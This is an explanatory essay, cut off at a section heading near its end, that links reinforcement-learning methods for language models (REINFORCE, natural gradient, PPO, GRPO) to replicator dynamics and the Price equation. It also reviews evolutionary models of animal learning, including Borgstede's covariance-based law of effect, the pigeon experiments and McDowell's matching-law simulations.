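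Lahkar and Seymour found that the variance of the starting policies also influences which equilibrium a group reaches in three-action games where players do best by coordinating. In another game, the average policy settled down while the learners continued to differ from one another. Hu and colleagues tested their own version of the continuity equation against simulations of 1,000 learners, averaged over 100 runs, and the predicted and simulated averages agreed well.

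### Different learners, one equation

Börgers and Sarin describe their result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". Economists who use the replicator equation need not assume that players are born, reproduce and die, because a player who learns can also produce the changes the equation describes. The theorem does not identify anything inside the learner that copies itself, or show that every process that follows this equation works like Cross learning.

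Other processes lead to the same equation, including imitation, in which people tend to copy others who are doing better. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm study another, in which the learner keeps a running total of the payoff each action would have given, including actions it did not choose, and converts the totals into probabilities with softmax. Each total grows at an average rate of fᵢ, so the probabilities change in proportion to exp(fᵢt), as in the replicator solution. Unlike a Cross learner, which keeps only its current probabilities, this learner keeps a record of how each action has performed.

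Q-learning, a standard method in AI, comes closer to choosing by expectation. The learner stores an estimate of each action's reward, adjusts the estimate when it tries the action, and tends to choose actions with high estimates. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a model of its average behavior with a replicator term, which favors actions with higher rewards, and an exploration term, which makes the probabilities more equal. The model assumes that the learner updates all its estimates at once, which ordinary Q-learning does not do. The model also works poorly for large groups, so *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, by Hu, Leung and colleagues, uses a continuity equation for them instead.

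A gradual shift toward actions that bring more reward is therefore weak evidence about how a learner chooses. The shift could come from habits that reward strengthens or from estimates of what each action will bring. A better test is to show the learner the reward from an action it did not choose. Suppose a learner of each kind takes an unrewarded action and sees action 1 yield a reward of 1. The learner with running totals adds 1 to action 1's total and becomes more likely to choose it, while the Cross learner's probabilities do not change.

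## Policy gradients as selection among sampled actions

A Cross learner directly updates its stored action probabilities, whereas a language model computes its probabilities from parameters, so reward can change its behavior only by changing those parameters. The training still has the form of selection, because the model samples varied actions and reward determines which of them become more likely. Whether the probabilities also follow the replicator equation depends on how the training method turns rewards into parameter changes.

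### REINFORCE as a covariance

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, the algorithm from which current policy gradient methods descend. Williams had in mind a network of simple units that act partly at random. After each trial every unit receives the same reward signal, with no information about how much that unit contributed. Each parameter θ then changes by:

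Δθ = α (r − b) × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ

Here α is the step size, r is the reward, b is a baseline, and π(a) is the probability of the action a that the network took. The last factor, the gradient of the action's log-probability, is positive if raising θ would make that action more likely and negative if it would make it less likely. A reward above the baseline therefore moves every parameter in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and a reward below the baseline does the opposite.

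Williams proved that, with a constant step size α, the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. On average, the network moves toward higher reward, although it never estimates that gradient or stores anything about how the environment assigns rewards.

The average update is also a covariance. Because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, raising θ can only move probability from some actions to others. The log-probability gradient, averaged over the actions, is therefore zero:

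Σₐ π(a) × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ = Σₐ ∂π(a)/∂θ = 0

Since this average is zero, the average product of reward and the log-probability gradient is simply their covariance:

E(Δθ) = α Cov(r, ∂ log π(a)/∂θ)

The baseline drops out, because subtracting a constant from every reward does not change a covariance.

The expected REINFORCE update has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, Cov(w, z), with the log-probability gradient in place of the trait z. When relative fitness w is 1 + α × advantage, the selection term equals α Cov(r, z), where r is the reward.

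In the three-action example, take θ to be h₃, the softmax score of action 3. The log-probability gradient is then 0.8 when the policy picks action 3 and −0.2 when it picks another action. This equals the trait "being action 3", which is 1 or 0, minus its average of 0.2. The gradient's covariance with reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.078. The Price equation's selection term for the same trait is also 0.078 per unit of step size, but it is the change in action 3's probability, while in REINFORCE 0.078 is the change in action 3's score.

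### Why a rare good action rises slowly

For a policy with a separate softmax score for each action, the expected update changes each score by αxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the general version of this formula. To see what happens to behavior, we have to pass the changes through softmax. For small steps:

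Δxᵢ = xᵢ (Δhᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼΔhⱼ)

The sum is the probability-weighted average change in score. In the example it is −0.0288 per unit of step size, so action 3's probability rises by 0.2 × (0.078 + 0.0288), or about 0.021. The replicator equation gives a rise of 0.078.

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Change in score (ordinary gradient) | Change in probability (ordinary gradient) | Change in probability (replicator equation) |
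|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.105 | −0.038 | −0.105 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | +0.027 | +0.017 | +0.027 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.39 | +0.078 | +0.021 | +0.078 |

Under the replicator equation, action 3 gains almost three times as much as action 2. Under the ordinary gradient, action 3 gains only slightly more, because its rarity limits its gain in two ways. The policy seldom samples action 3, so its score seldom increases. Each increase also has little effect, because softmax turns a given rise in score into a rise in probability roughly proportional to the action's current probability.

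A single trial shows the second effect. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and there is no baseline. If the policy takes action 3 and gets a reward of 1, Cross's rule raises that action's probability from 0.2 to 0.28, while REINFORCE raises it to about 0.22. If the policy instead takes action 1 and gets the same reward, Cross's rule raises that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.55, while REINFORCE raises it to about 0.52. Cross's rule therefore increases the rare action's probability more than the common one's, while REINFORCE increases each by about 0.02.

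With two actions the gap is easy to write down. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, give the average change under the ordinary gradient as:

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)² ΔG

Here x is the probability of one action and ΔG is the expected reward for that action minus the expected reward for the other. The replicator equation has x(1 − x) in place of 2x²(1 − x)². The ordinary gradient therefore changes x half as fast as the replicator equation does when x is 0.5, and about a fiftieth as fast when x is 0.01.

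With three or more actions, the best action can even become less likely for a while. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the mean rewards are 0.6, 0 and 0.7. The replicator equation raises the probability of action 3 by 0.021 per unit of step size. The ordinary gradient lowers it by about 0.002, because action 1 is nearly as good and much more common, so its score rises more than three times as fast. This drop is temporary if the program can compute the gradient exactly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* cites a proof that the policy then approaches the best one in the long run.

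### The natural gradient gives the replicator equation

A gradient is the direction of steepest improvement, and steepness depends on how one measures distance. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, illustrate this with a journey from Rome to Chicago. The two cities have nearly the same latitude, so a traveler who measures distance in degrees of latitude and longitude heads almost due west, but the shortest route on the globe starts toward the north-west. For the ordinary gradient, the size of a step is how far the parameters move, which is like counting degrees, while for the natural gradient it is how much the policy's probabilities change.

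In practice, this means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, whose entries are the covariances between the log-probability gradients of the different parameters. For a policy with one softmax score per action, the multiplication cancels the factor xᵢ, and each score changes by the advantage alone:

Δhᵢ = α (fᵢ − f̄)

The advantages average to zero, so softmax turns these changes into:

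Δxᵢ = αxᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation, and it gives −0.105, +0.027 and +0.078 in the example. The natural gradient matches it exactly in the limit of small steps. In a step of any size, the natural gradient multiplies each probability by an exponential of the action's value and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets out. At a step size of 0.1, the results differ from those in the replicator table by at most about 0.0001.

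Unlike the ordinary gradient, the natural gradient gives the same small change in behavior whichever parameters the programmer uses to describe the policy. Suppose that the parameters are the probabilities themselves and that the learner knows every action's mean reward. The ordinary gradient then compares each reward with the plain average of the three, 0.5, and changes the probabilities by −0.3, 0 and +0.3 per unit of step size, however rare each action is. Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that this kind of gradient ascent differs from the replicator equation only in using equal weights instead of the current probabilities. With equal weights, a learner could start taking an action whose probability was zero, which the replicator equation rules out.

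REINFORCE can also reproduce Cross learning. Williams considered a learner that chooses between two actions and has one parameter, p, the probability of choosing the first. If the step size is proportional to p(1 − p) and rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE becomes an older rule called linear reward-inaction, which is Cross's rule for this case. The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p).

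### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, turned the comparison into a training method. They first showed how the ordinary softmax gradient can fail in matching pennies when the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner has almost stopped playing tails, so it is slow to return when tails starts to win.

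Hennes and colleagues measured the learner's regret, the gap between its total reward and the total it would have received by always taking the best single action. When they tuned the step size for each length of game, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner that followed a discrete version of the replicator equation had constant regret in the same game.

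The remedy changes one line of the program. It multiplies each action's advantage by the gradient of the action's score, bypassing softmax, instead of by the gradient of its probability. When every action has a separate score, this gives the replicator equation in discrete steps. In a neural network, it amounts to using the natural gradient at the output and the ordinary gradient everywhere else. This takes much less computation than a full natural gradient, which would require inverting a Fisher matrix for all the network's parameters.

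The team tested small networks on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel, with 40 random starting networks for each method, and made the tests harder by reversing the rewards partway through training. In all three games, the new method approached equilibrium faster than the ordinary gradient, and it finished closer to equilibrium. Quick recovery of a neglected action matters a great deal under these conditions. The method would help less if rewards stayed fixed and good actions were already common.

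### How common policies pull ahead

The ordinary gradient also changes the relative probabilities of equally good actions. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions that are always rewarded, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a third that is never rewarded. Both good actions have an advantage of 0.4. Under the replicator equation they grow at the same rate, so the first stays twice as common as the second. Under the ordinary gradient the first action's score rises by 0.16 per unit of step size and the second's by 0.08, so the first becomes more than twice as common.

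Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved the same result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for mixtures of whole policies, each of which is a way of responding to every prompt. In their model, the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks toward zero. Among the policies with the highest reward, those that start out more common grow relative to the others.

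They then built a language model that roughly fits this description by fine-tuning a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. The model replied as each character about half the time.

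In the second stage, the model received a reward for each correct answer to a question labeled A. It came to reply as Alice almost every time, although the reward did not depend on the name. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the two sets differed only in their labels. Training on B questions instead led the model to reply as Bob.

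The result is hard to explain as a loss of knowledge, but it is what one would expect if reward selected between two existing policies. The case is artificial because the researchers installed both policies and named each one to make it visible. Ordinary models may not contain separate policies like these.

### Policy gradients among other learners

Russell and colleagues used the two-action formula to study a population of learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains b if its partner cooperates, and gains a smaller amount c by defecting, whatever the partner does. If partners stay together for the whole game, or change after every round, every learner drifts toward defection on average, and the population ends up defecting.

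Cooperation can grow under a rule called Out-for-Tat, in which two players stay together only if both have just cooperated. A player who cooperates in the first round then has a chance of keeping a cooperative partner for the second. In a game of two rounds, the expected gain from cooperating is:

ΔG = b × V − 2c

Here V is the variance of the learners' probabilities of cooperating. If all the learners have the same probability, V is zero, and keeping a partner is no better than drawing a new one. Since V cannot exceed 0.25, b must be more than eight times c for cooperation to grow in a game this short, but the required ratio is lower in longer games.

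These learners need two kinds of variation. Each one must sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, or x²(1 − x)² is zero and the learner doesn't change. The learners must also differ from one another, which Cross learning in a fixed game did not require. As cooperation grows, the learners become more alike and V shrinks, and cooperation stops growing when b × V has fallen to 2c. Russell and colleagues prove that the population therefore stops before reaching full cooperation.

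### PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE is noisy, because a few lucky or unlucky samples can dominate an update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this in two ways. As *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, it trains a second neural network to predict the expected reward, and uses the predictions as a baseline. It also limits how far the policy can profitably move after each round of sampling. For each token, the update tries to increase:

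min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. This ratio is the token's relative fitness. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the clipping parameter ε to 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not further improve PPO's objective. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 does not further improve it either. When the first update starts, the ratio of the new probability to the old is exactly 1, so clipping does nothing and PPO follows the same gradient as REINFORCE with a baseline.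 Clipping matters when the program makes several updates from the same samples.

Another form of PPO penalizes distance from the current policy instead of clipping. The best new policy under this penalty multiplies each action's old probability by an exponential of that action's estimated value, as the natural gradient does. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the policy updates as closely connected to the replicator equation in the limit of small steps. Its proofs concern extremely wide two-layer networks, so they are a better guide to the method's logic than to a language model's exact behavior.

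GRPO, the DeepSeek method, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the second network. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), the two methods differ only in how they calculate the advantage. In GRPO, the group of answers to one prompt acts as a small population, and its average reward, used as the baseline, corresponds to mean fitness. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when most of the other answers in the group are wrong.

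The version of GRPO in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) defines each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group average. Ignoring clipping, the update for one prompt is the group average of each answer's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, which equals the covariance between reward and that gradient within the group. With eight answers, this update has on average the same direction as the covariance under the full policy but seven eighths of its size, because each answer counts toward the average it is compared with.

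The more common version also divides by the standard deviation, which makes selection stronger on some prompts than on others. A right answer has an advantage of 1 if four of eight answers are right, and about 2.6 if it is the only one. Rare successes on hard questions get extra weight, but the division does not change the relative advantages of answers to the same prompt.

Selection also reduces the variation it works on. Cui and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible tokens, in training runs of 2,400 update steps with 11 models. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. They trace the change in entropy to another covariance, between an action's log-probability and its advantage. When the more probable actions are better, the covariance is positive and the policy becomes less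 varied. In the three-action example it is negative, because the best action is the rarest, so variety would increase at first. In the language models it stayed mostly positive, so the models already tended to give better tokens higher probability.

### Where neural networks depart from the replicator equation

The natural gradient matches the replicator equation only if training can change each action's score separately. In a neural network, the same parameters influence many answers to many prompts. Suppose, in the example, that a single parameter raises or lowers the scores of actions 1 and 3 together, while action 2's score is fixed. The pair's average reward is about 0.37, below the policy's average of 0.41. The natural gradient therefore lowers both scores, which changes the probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 by about −0.019, +0.027 and −0.008. Action 3 becomes less likely even though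 it is the best of the three.

Raab and colleagues proved that, even in such cases, the natural gradient brings the actions' relative growth rates closer to those in the replicator equation than any other parameter update could, when errors on common actions count for more. How close depends on the network. Sharing parameters is also essential for training language models, which may never produce the same long answer twice. Training would achieve little if each update affected only the answer that earned the reward. People disagree about whether such sharing undermines the selection reading altogether.

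Clipping weakens the link between reward and the growth of a token's probability. Once a token's probability ratio reaches the limit, its own gradient stops raising the ratio, however large the advantage. Updates for other tokens can still push the ratio past the limit.

Many training runs also add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. With such a penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(fᵢ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.5, the policy in the example settles at probabilities of about 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39, whereas selection by reward alone would raise the probability of action 3 to 1. The penalty works much like the mutation term in the modified Cross rule, with the starting model as the fixed mix. Cui and colleagues left this penalty out by default.

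The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, adds another difference. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes the common optimizer Adam as combining momentum with a rescaling of each parameter's step. Momentum carries part of earlier updates into the current one, so the policy can keep changing for a while even if all the latest answers earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, change would stop at once.

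Such differences may be large enough to make predictions inaccurate. Cui and colleagues reported that their covariance matched the measured changes in entropy, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two. It suggested that the theory fails because it assumes plain gradient steps, while actual training uses a different optimizer.

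The Price equation still holds in all these cases, provided that w is an answer's actual change in probability and not a value calculated from its reward. Soubki and colleagues measure w directly by running the same sampled answer through the model before and after an update. In a neural network, w can be below 1 for a correct answer and above 1 for an answer that the model never sampled during training.

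## Price-equation and evolutionary models of animal behavior

A researcher can read the probability that a language model gives an answer before and after an update, but a psychologist has to infer a pigeon's probabilities from what it does over many occasions. To turn Skinner's thesis into a quantitative theory of animal learning, psychologists also have to decide what the population is and in what sense a piece of behavior can have offspring.

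### Behavior as a population

In *Selection by consequences, behavioral evolution, and the price equation*, Baum (2017) restated selection by consequences as a Price equation. The population is an animal's behavior in one set of trials, and the offspring are its behavior in a later set. The trait can be any measure of that behavior, such as the share of time the animal spends on one activity. The fitness of a kind of behavior is its share of the later set divided by its share of the earlier one. Baum applied the equation to response rates, choices between two sources of reward, and self-control.

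Suppose a rat presses the left lever in 5 of its first 10 trials and in 7 of the next 10. Left presses have a relative fitness of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and right presses 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the trait is 1 for a left press and 0 for a right press, its covariance with fitness is 0.5 × 1.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the change in the share of left presses.

The equation has to hold, because the fitnesses come from counting the later presses. Baum accepted this, calling the equation "not a theory, but a derived identity" that is useful for analysis. A harder problem is that we can't tell from the rat's record which early press produced which later one, whereas a young moth has particular parents.

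### The multilevel model

In *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, Borgstede and Eggert (2021) avoided this problem by treating whole animals as the members of the population. Fitness keeps its biological meaning (an animal's contribution to the future population), and learning enters through the transmission term. They called the result the multilevel model of behavioral selection.

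The derivation starts with the ordinary Price equation, in which the trait b is a behavior, such as the average time each pigeon in a population spends pecking. Over a short period, each surviving bird counts as its own offspring. The selection term then measures natural selection among the birds, and the transmission term, E(w Δb), measures the average change in behavior within individual birds, including change due to learning.

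The next step splits each bird's own change in the same way. The population is now a set of behavioral episodes, which are repeated occasions of the same kind, such as daily sessions in the same box:

wᵢΔbᵢ = Cov(wᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + E(wᵢⱼ Δbᵢⱼ)

Here i stands for the bird and j for the episode. The difficulty is that an episode has no fitness of its own, since only the whole bird survives or reproduces. Borgstede and Eggert therefore replaced the fitness of an episode with a prediction. Birds that get more food tend to leave more descendants, so a straight line can relate fitness to the amount of food, p. Its slope, β, is the rise in expected fitness for each extra unit of food. With the bird's own fitness set to 1, the equation becomes:

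Δb = β Cov(b, p) + δ

This is the covariance-based law of effect. If a bird gets more food in sessions when it pecks more, the covariance is positive and selection increases pecking. The effect is larger if food matters more to fitness. The last term, δ, is the residual.

The three-action example shows how close this is to Cross learning. Let each choice be an episode, let b be 1 when the learner takes action 3 and 0 otherwise, and let p be the reward. The covariance is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.41) = 0.078. If β is 0.1, selection raises the probability of action 3 by 0.0078, the same as the expected change under Cross's rule with a step size of 0.1. Unlike the step size, which is a property of the learner, β describes how reward relates to survival and reproduction in a population.

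Borgstede's *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* (2021) rewrites the covariance as the variance of the behavior times the extra food that each unit of the behavior brings. If a bird does the same thing in every session, the variance is zero, so selection cannot change its behavior. The article also explains why animals should learn in this way. A mechanism that shifts behavior in the direction of the covariance will, on average, raise an animal's fitness, so natural selection should favor it. This does not guarantee that any particular animal has such a mechanism, or that its learning is proportional to the covariance.

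### Reinforcers as predictors of fitness

In this model a reinforcer is anything that predicts fitness and that the animal's behavior can change. Food is a positive predictor and physical threat a negative one. A signal that food is available can also be a predictor, which is how the model accounts for learned reinforcers.

Borgstede (2020), in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, linked reinforcers to fitness to avoid circular explanations. Skinner's definition works in a laboratory, but elsewhere observers often identify the reinforcer only after the behavior has increased, and then cite the reinforcer to explain the increase. The link to fitness provides a separate criterion for identifying reinforcers and also explains why animals of the same species should value similar things.

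The criterion is hard to apply, however. A reinforcer can keep its power after its link to survival has weakened, as in Skinner's example of sugar. The relevant slope must therefore describe the conditions in which the species evolved, and researchers can seldom measure those conditions directly.

### The residual term

The residual, δ, contains every change in behavior not caused by selection. A pigeon may peck less because it is tired, ill or less hungry than the day before, or peck more because it has grown stronger. In the original Price equation, the corresponding term covers mutation and direct effects of the environment, such as a change in diet that alters body weight.

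The residual δ also includes any error in the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that selection will raise the probability of action 3 by 0.0078, but the probability falls by 0.02. Setting δ to −0.0278 makes the equation hold. A researcher therefore has to specify δ in advance to test the model.

The original derivation also assumed that the animals differed only in the behavior under study. Borgstede removed this restriction in 2024 by dividing the population into classes, such as age groups or the inhabitants of different food patches. The law keeps its form, but β becomes a sum of the reinforcer's effects on an animal's prospects of entering each class, with each effect weighted by how much members of that class contribute to the future population. The extension justifies applying the model to birds that differ from one another, but it doesn't provide parameter values for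 any real species.

### Nine pigeons and sixty holes

In *Model-based estimates for operant selection*, Borgstede and Anselme (2024) made the first attempt to measure the selection term in an experiment. They reanalyzed videos of nine hungry pigeons searching for food on a board with 60 holes. Tape with a cross-shaped cut covered each hole, so a bird could push its beak through but could not see inside from a distance. The 30 holes on one side each held a seed or a pea, and the other 30 were empty. Red and green signs marked the two sides. The food changed sides between trials, but for each bird the same color always marked the side with food.

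The analysis compared the first and last of four days of training. It split each bird's rate of finding food into three factors:

food per unit of time = share of time on the food side × pecks per unit of time there × food items per peck

To estimate selection, Borgstede and Anselme assumed that without it, each bird would have found food at the same rate on Day 4 as on Day 1. Pigeon 118, for example, spent 70% of its time on the food side on Day 1 and 79% on Day 4, when it also pecked faster. At its Day 4 pecking rate, it could have matched its Day 1 food rate by spending only 44% of its time there. The estimate of selection is therefore 0.79 minus 0.44, or 0.35. Since the share rose by only 0.09, the residual is −0.26.

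The averages for the nine birds were:

| Measure | Day 1 | Day 4 | Observed change | Estimated selection | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the food side | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.38 | −0.42 |
| Pecks per unit of time | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| Food items per peck | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Only one of the three observed changes, the improvement in food per peck, was statistically significant. All three selection estimates were significant, and each was positive for every bird. Borgstede and Anselme concluded that selection had been effective even where the raw data did not show it.

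That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about Day 4. Their appendix shows that each estimate equals the rise in the food rate divided by a positive number. Every bird found food faster on Day 4, so every estimate had to be positive, however the bird's behavior had changed. Pigeon 91 cut its time on the food side from 89% to 48%, but its estimated selection for spending time there was still positive, at 0.12.

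The method also can't show which part of the behavior selection changed. The formula gives the same percentage of the Day 4 value for all three measures (about 44% for Pigeon 118). Borgstede and Anselme acknowledge that the estimates are not independent, and that each applies only if selection acted on that measure alone. The significance tests therefore add little to the finding that all nine birds became faster at getting food. Practice at pulling seeds through the tape, or growing used to the board, could also have helped make them faster.

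The main analysis also assumed that pigeons search systematically and avoid holes they have already emptied, so that each peck has the same chance of success until the food runs out. Assuming random searching instead changed the estimates but not the overall pattern.

### McDowell's evolving behaviors

The multilevel model does not specify how an animal learns. McDowell, a psychologist at Emory University, began in 2004 with a mechanism for learning, a computer model in which a virtual animal's population of potential behaviors evolves. Popa (2009), in *The Effects of Hamming Distances in a Computational Model*, describes a repertoire of 100 behaviors, each a string of ones and zeros.

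At each moment the program picks one of the 100 at random, and the virtual animal performs it. If 20 of them count as pecks at the left key, the chance of a left peck is 0.2. The program then replaces the whole population:

1. If the behavior earned a reward, behaviors similar to it become more likely to be parents. Otherwise the program picks parents at random.
2. Each new behavior combines digits from two parents.
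3. A fixed proportion of the new behaviors mutate. In one version, a single digit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The cycle then begins again. According to Emory University's description of the model, these rules are the entire theory. In the Price equation, the choice of parents produces the selection term, while recombination and mutation produce the transmission term. A behavior that has disappeared can return by mutation, which is impossible under Cross's rule.

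### The matching law

McDowell's main test was the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed around 1960. Under this law, an animal divides its responses among several options in the same proportions as the rewards it gets from them. If a pigeon gets 40 of its 60 food deliveries from the left key, it should make two thirds of its pecks there. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists studies that support the law in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people.

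This is different from probability matching. The person who guessed the left lamp 70% of the time got 84% of their rewards from the left (0.49 out of 0.58), so 70% is too few left guesses to satisfy the matching law.

Experimenters usually study the law with two sources that refill at unpredictable times and hold their food until the animal collects it. Even the poorer source is worth an occasional visit, because food may have arrived since the last one. Animals in these experiments commonly undermatch, meaning that they choose the richer source less often than the law predicts. A more general version of the law, which *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* sets out, allows for this:

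B₁/B₂ = k (R₁/R₂)ᵃ

B₁ and B₂ are the responses or time given to each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards from each. The constant k represents a bias toward one option, such as a preferred side. An exponent a of 1 gives strict matching, and a lower exponent gives undermatching. If one source supplies four times as much food as the other and there is no bias, an animal that matches strictly makes 80% of its responses at the richer source. With an exponent of 0.8, it makes about 75% there.

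McDowell and Caron (2007, *Undermatching is an emergent property of selection by consequences*) ran virtual animals on schedules with unpredictable rewards and fitted the exponent of the matching equation to their behavior. The exponent was close to 1 when 1% of behaviors mutated in each generation. It fell to 0.83 when the rate was 10%, and stayed there at higher rates. Experiments with live animals typically give about 0.80.

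In later simulations, the options differed in both the frequency and size of rewards. Over a range of moderate mutation rates, the average exponents were 0.83 for frequency and 0.68 for size, again comparable to those of live animals.

These results are impressive because the matching law was not written into the program. The mutation rate is adjustable, but this matters less because more than one value gives a realistic exponent. Mutation also explains undermatching in the model, because it keeps turning some of the favored behaviors into others, which makes preferences less extreme than rewards alone would make them.

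But matching does not prove that evolution of this kind happens inside an animal, because quite different mechanisms also produce it. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* derives the general law from a model of how animals move toward reward. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) treats matching as something that any acceptable model of choice between such sources must reproduce. It therefore also compares four models on details that are harder to predict than overall proportions, including the times between responses and how the chance of switching depends on how long an animal has stayed with one option.

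The multilevel model also leads to matching, but in a different way. Suppose an animal varies how it divides its time between two patches whose food renews at unpredictable times. If it spends nearly all its time at the richer patch, it gets more food on days when it visits the other one more. Time at the richer patch then has a negative covariance with food, so selection reduces that time. The division stops changing when the covariance reaches zero, which happens at the division that yields the most food. For patches of this kind, that division also satisfies the matching law.

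However, *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* notes that animals often match even when another strategy would bring more reward. Suppose one source gives four items for every minute of pecking, while another receives one item about once a minute and holds it until the pigeon takes it. A pigeon that matches spends about a quarter of its time at the second source and gets about four items a minute in all. Brief, frequent visits to the second source would leave more time for the first and bring more food.

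If animals match in such a case, their behavior has stopped changing at a point where the covariance is not zero. A possible reply, found in Borgstede's 2020 article, is that learning needs to maximize reinforcement only on average, and only in the conditions to which natural selection has adapted the species. This is reasonable, since an experimenter's apparatus may resemble nothing in the pigeon's evolutionary past. But it also makes the theory harder to refute unless someone can say in advance which conditions qualify.

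### An identity in need of assumptions

Borgstede and Anselme accept that the covariance-based law of effect is as irrefutable as the Price equation behind it. They compare it to Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. A physicist can use that law to predict how a particular object will move only after adding a formula for the force, such as the one for gravity.

The comparison is fair, but it sets a high standard. Physicists can use the same formula for gravity to predict the paths of a dropped stone and a planet. The pigeon analysis has no equivalent formula, because it calculated selection from changes that had already happened and never estimated how much food contributes to a pigeon's fitness. A stronger test would fit β in one experiment, then use it with the covariance measured in a second experiment to predict how fast behavior changes there.

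Borgstede and Eggert show that the model can account for several established findings, including blocking and response deprivation. In blocking, an animal that has already learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone added to the light, because the tone predicts nothing new. In response deprivation, access to an activity that an experimenter has restricted can reinforce another behavior. Because these findings were decades old when the model appeared, they support it less than a successful new prediction would.

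The choice of what counts as an episode can also decide whether the model fits. In *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, Baum (2026) cites experiments with pigeons, rats and children in which a reward for one response signaled that the next reward would come from a different one. The signal outweighed any tendency to repeat the rewarded response. Cross's rule and McDowell's basic algorithm would both make the response that was just rewarded more likely. The covariance-based law can fit the result if the researcher treats "just after a reward on the left" as a separate kind of occasion, on which going right covaries with food. But the law predicts the result only if the researcher chooses the occasions before seeing the data.

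Baum now gives up the idea that reinforcers strengthen behavior. In his 2026 account, events that matter to survival and reproduction induce activities, or prompt them by their presence. Food prompts the pecking that produces it, along with other activities that compete with pecking for time. Each activity's share of an animal's time depends on its competitive weight, which Baum calculates as:

V = cxˢ

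Here x is the rate, amount or immediacy of the food, and c and s are constants for that activity. If s is larger for the competing activities than for pecking, more food will reduce pecking. This prediction comes from the power function, since the Price equation would hold whether pecking rose or fell.

Baum still writes that activities are selected when they covary with such events. But as Gardner points out, a covariance describes selection only if one of its variables can be interpreted as relative fitness. McDowell's program meets this condition because each behavior in it has parents and may have offspring. In the multilevel model, a pigeon's pecking covaries with food, but sessions in which the bird eats more do not leave more descendants than other sessions.

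## Is it selection, or only similar arithmetic?

Critics of the selection view think the whole comparison is undermined by gaps such as the lack of reproduction, since a pigeon's better sessions don't produce descendants. Tonneau and Sokolowski (2001), in *Is operant selectionism coherent?*, conclude that general analogies between natural selection and reinforcement are too superficial to be of much scientific use. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain general Evolutionary Process*, take the opposite view and defend learning as an evolutionary process in its own right. They think the word "learning" explains too little by itself, and they quote the behavior analysts Glenn and Field, who compare it to the way people attributed changes in living things to "evolution" before Darwin identified the processes responsible. The critics accept that learning needs such an account, but deny that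 selection is the right process.

### Is anything copied?

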